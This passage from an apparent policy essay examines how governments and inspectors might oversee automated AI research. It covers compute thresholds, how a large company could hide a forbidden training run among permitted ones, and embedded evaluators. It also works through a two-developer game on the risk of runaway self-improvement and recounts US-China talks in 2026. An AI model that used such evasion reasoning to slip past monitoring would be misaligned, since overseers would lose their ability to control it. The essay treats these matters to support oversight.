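A lower threshold would cover more models but would be harder to enforce. A leading chip of 2023 does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model. At that speed, a site with 100,000 chips needs about a month to do 10²⁶ operations, and one with 10,000 chips can do 10²⁵ in the same time. The smaller site needs only about a tenth as much electricity, so it is easier to overlook. A company with a million chips could do 10²⁶ operations in three days, using less than 1 percent of its computing for the year, so it could easily hide a forbidden run among permitted ones.

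Counting chips would still be worthwhile. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A country with very few chips can't automate research on a large scale. But a limit on the size of a single training run is now a poor guide to how capable the model will be.

Even perfect monitoring of chips wouldn't reveal whether a person or an AI decided what to run. Only someone inside the company could find out, by reading its records and questioning its staff. Outsiders also can't test the models that matter most. Tests before release would miss a model that a company uses every day to build its successor but never releases. Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 researchers in their study expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best research models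 for their own use. This is already happening to some extent. In November, Anthropic's strongest model was unreleased and scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best public Claude.

Embedded evaluators are therefore the most promising way to check on automated research, even though they cannot punish anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having them. A government could require its own companies to have them, but it is much harder to imagine the United States or China admitting the other's inspectors to its leading AI laboratories.

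Inspectors would have to catch violations quickly. If they had a 20 percent chance each quarter of noticing that a company had broken the rules, they would take 15 months on average to catch it. If automation made research ten times as fast, the company could do work in that time that would once have taken more than 12 years.

### How much time a restriction would buy

A restriction that covers only some developers lasts until the others catch up. The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best open-weight model, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

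If the leading American companies stopped improving their models while everyone else continued, open models might therefore match today's best public ones by the spring of 2027. Matching the companies' unreleased models would take somewhat longer. Anthropic's best public model in early December scored lower than an internal model the company already had in September, so its real lead is perhaps two or three months longer.

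The gap could also last longer than these figures suggest. Trailing developers learn from the leaders' products and publications, so they might slow down if the leaders stopped. They may also have fewer chips, which would matter more if they had to make discoveries themselves.

Three to seven months is enough for some useful safety work, but much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In November, according to 机器之心, he said Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A company that is a few months ahead can delay that long on its own and keep its lead, but it would fall behind during a two-year delay unless its rivals waited too.

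### Why developers might go ahead anyway

In Conitzer's game, two developers need no agreement if each project harms each of them only a quarter as much as it benefits its owner, because both then gain by going ahead. If the harm is greater, the game can become a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both go ahead although they would be better off if both stopped. If the danger is large but all or nothing, the game is closer to a Stag Hunt, and both stopping and both going ahead are stable outcomes.

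The two developers might reach the worse of these outcomes out of habit. In Conitzer's story of the flammable house, the neighbours have always lit tiny candles without harm. One day only huge candles are for sale, and each neighbour still expects the other to light one. AI developers have long expected one another to continue developing weaker systems, and they may expect the same with self-improving ones.

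His game also treats self-improvement as a button that a developer either presses or doesn't, but companies automate a little more of their research each month, and there may be no clear moment of decision. Conitzer suggests that a red line could create such a moment. Without a red line, a developer who wants to stop when its rival stops can't tell whether the rival has stopped.

### An illustration with two developers

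In a slightly different game, much depends on what each developer believes. Each developer gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back from full automation. If only one runs a fully automated pipeline, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both run one, they get 1 each, because they have given up the benefits of caution and neither has a lead. Each pipeline independently has a probability q of causing a disaster, which would leave both developers with −10 instead of these payoffs.

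If its rival holds back, a developer that runs can expect 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. This is more than the 3 it gets by holding back only if q is below 1/14, or about 7.1 percent.

If the rival runs, a developer that holds back can expect −10q. If it runs as well, both avoid disaster with probability (1 − q)², so it can expect 11(1 − q)² − 10. Running is better if

11(1 − q)² − 10 > −10q, which is the same as (1 − q)(1 − 11q) > 0,

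and therefore if q is below 1/11, or about 9.1 percent.

The two thresholds differ because a developer has more to lose when its rival holds back. Running gains it 1 whether or not the rival runs, but a disaster lowers its payoff by 14 (from 4 to −10) if it runs alone and by 11 (from 1 to −10) if both run.

| Chance of disaster from each pipeline | Both hold back | One runs alone | Both run | Best choice |
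|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 3 each | 3.3 for the runner, −0.5 for the other | −0.07 each | Always run |
| **8%** | 3 each | 2.88 for the runner, −0.8 for the other | −0.69 each | Match the other |
| **10%** | 3 each | 2.6 for the runner, −1 for the other | −1.09 each | Always hold back |

At a 5 percent risk, both developers run, although both would be far better off if neither did. Inspection alone doesn't help, because each would run even if it could see the other holding back, so an agreement also needs a penalty. Running alone gains a developer 0.3, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.6. If both developers thought the risk was only 1 percent, running alone would gain 0.86, and the penalty would have to be almost three times as large. Convincing developers that the danger is real therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce.

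At 8 percent, inspection can be enough without any penalty, because each developer wants to hold back if it is at least 48 percent sure that the other will. Inspectors can provide that confidence, and then neither developer has a reason to cheat. At 7.5 percent, each needs to be about 76 percent sure, so the inspectors have to be better.

Suppose one developer thinks the risk is 5 percent and the other thinks it is 8 percent. The first will run whatever the other does. The second would have held back with a like-minded rival, but it knows the first will run, so it runs too. Good inspectors would only confirm that the first is running. Even two developers who both think the risk is 8 percent may run if each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is 5 percent. Shared belief about the risk therefore matters as much as inspection, and each developer needs to know that the other shares it.

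The thresholds come from invented payoffs, so they shouldn't be taken as estimates. If the payoff for a disaster were −100 instead of −10, the thresholds would fall to 0.96 and 0.99 percent, and even a purely selfish developer would hold back at a risk of 1 percent. The developers therefore have to agree on how bad a disaster would be as well as how likely it is. Shared evidence could help with both. Companies could, for example, publish full accounts of their accidents and let foreign scientists repeat their safety tests.

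### The United States and China after Shenzhen

In late 2026 the two governments that matter most did not share such a belief, at least in public. Interviews that Field and colleagues conducted the year before suggest one reason. Researchers who knew the Chinese AI community told them that people there widely doubted an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that the country's companies were focused on applications and mainly wanted to make money. A few interviews can't show what Chinese officials believe, but a government that considers runaway self-improvement unrealistic has little reason to give up anything to prevent it.

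The US and Chinese governments had made a modest start. At a September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Within the US, the White House relied on voluntary promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

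The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Xi's phrase would fit a ban on fully automated research, but also almost any other policy.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the most specific result the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This red line is based on human decisions, as a limit on automated research would be, but it covers the use of weapons and doesn't restrict how either country develops AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent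 also says that American companies need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A developer in the game would take this view if it feared the 0 it gets when its rival runs alone more than it feared a disaster.

The United States and China were also still in dispute over AI chips and export controls, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new rules to strain relations.

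These controls may slow Chinese AI research, but they could make a later agreement harder to check. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. American officials can track the chips that American companies sell, but they would need China's cooperation to count the chips China makes itself.

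Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle.
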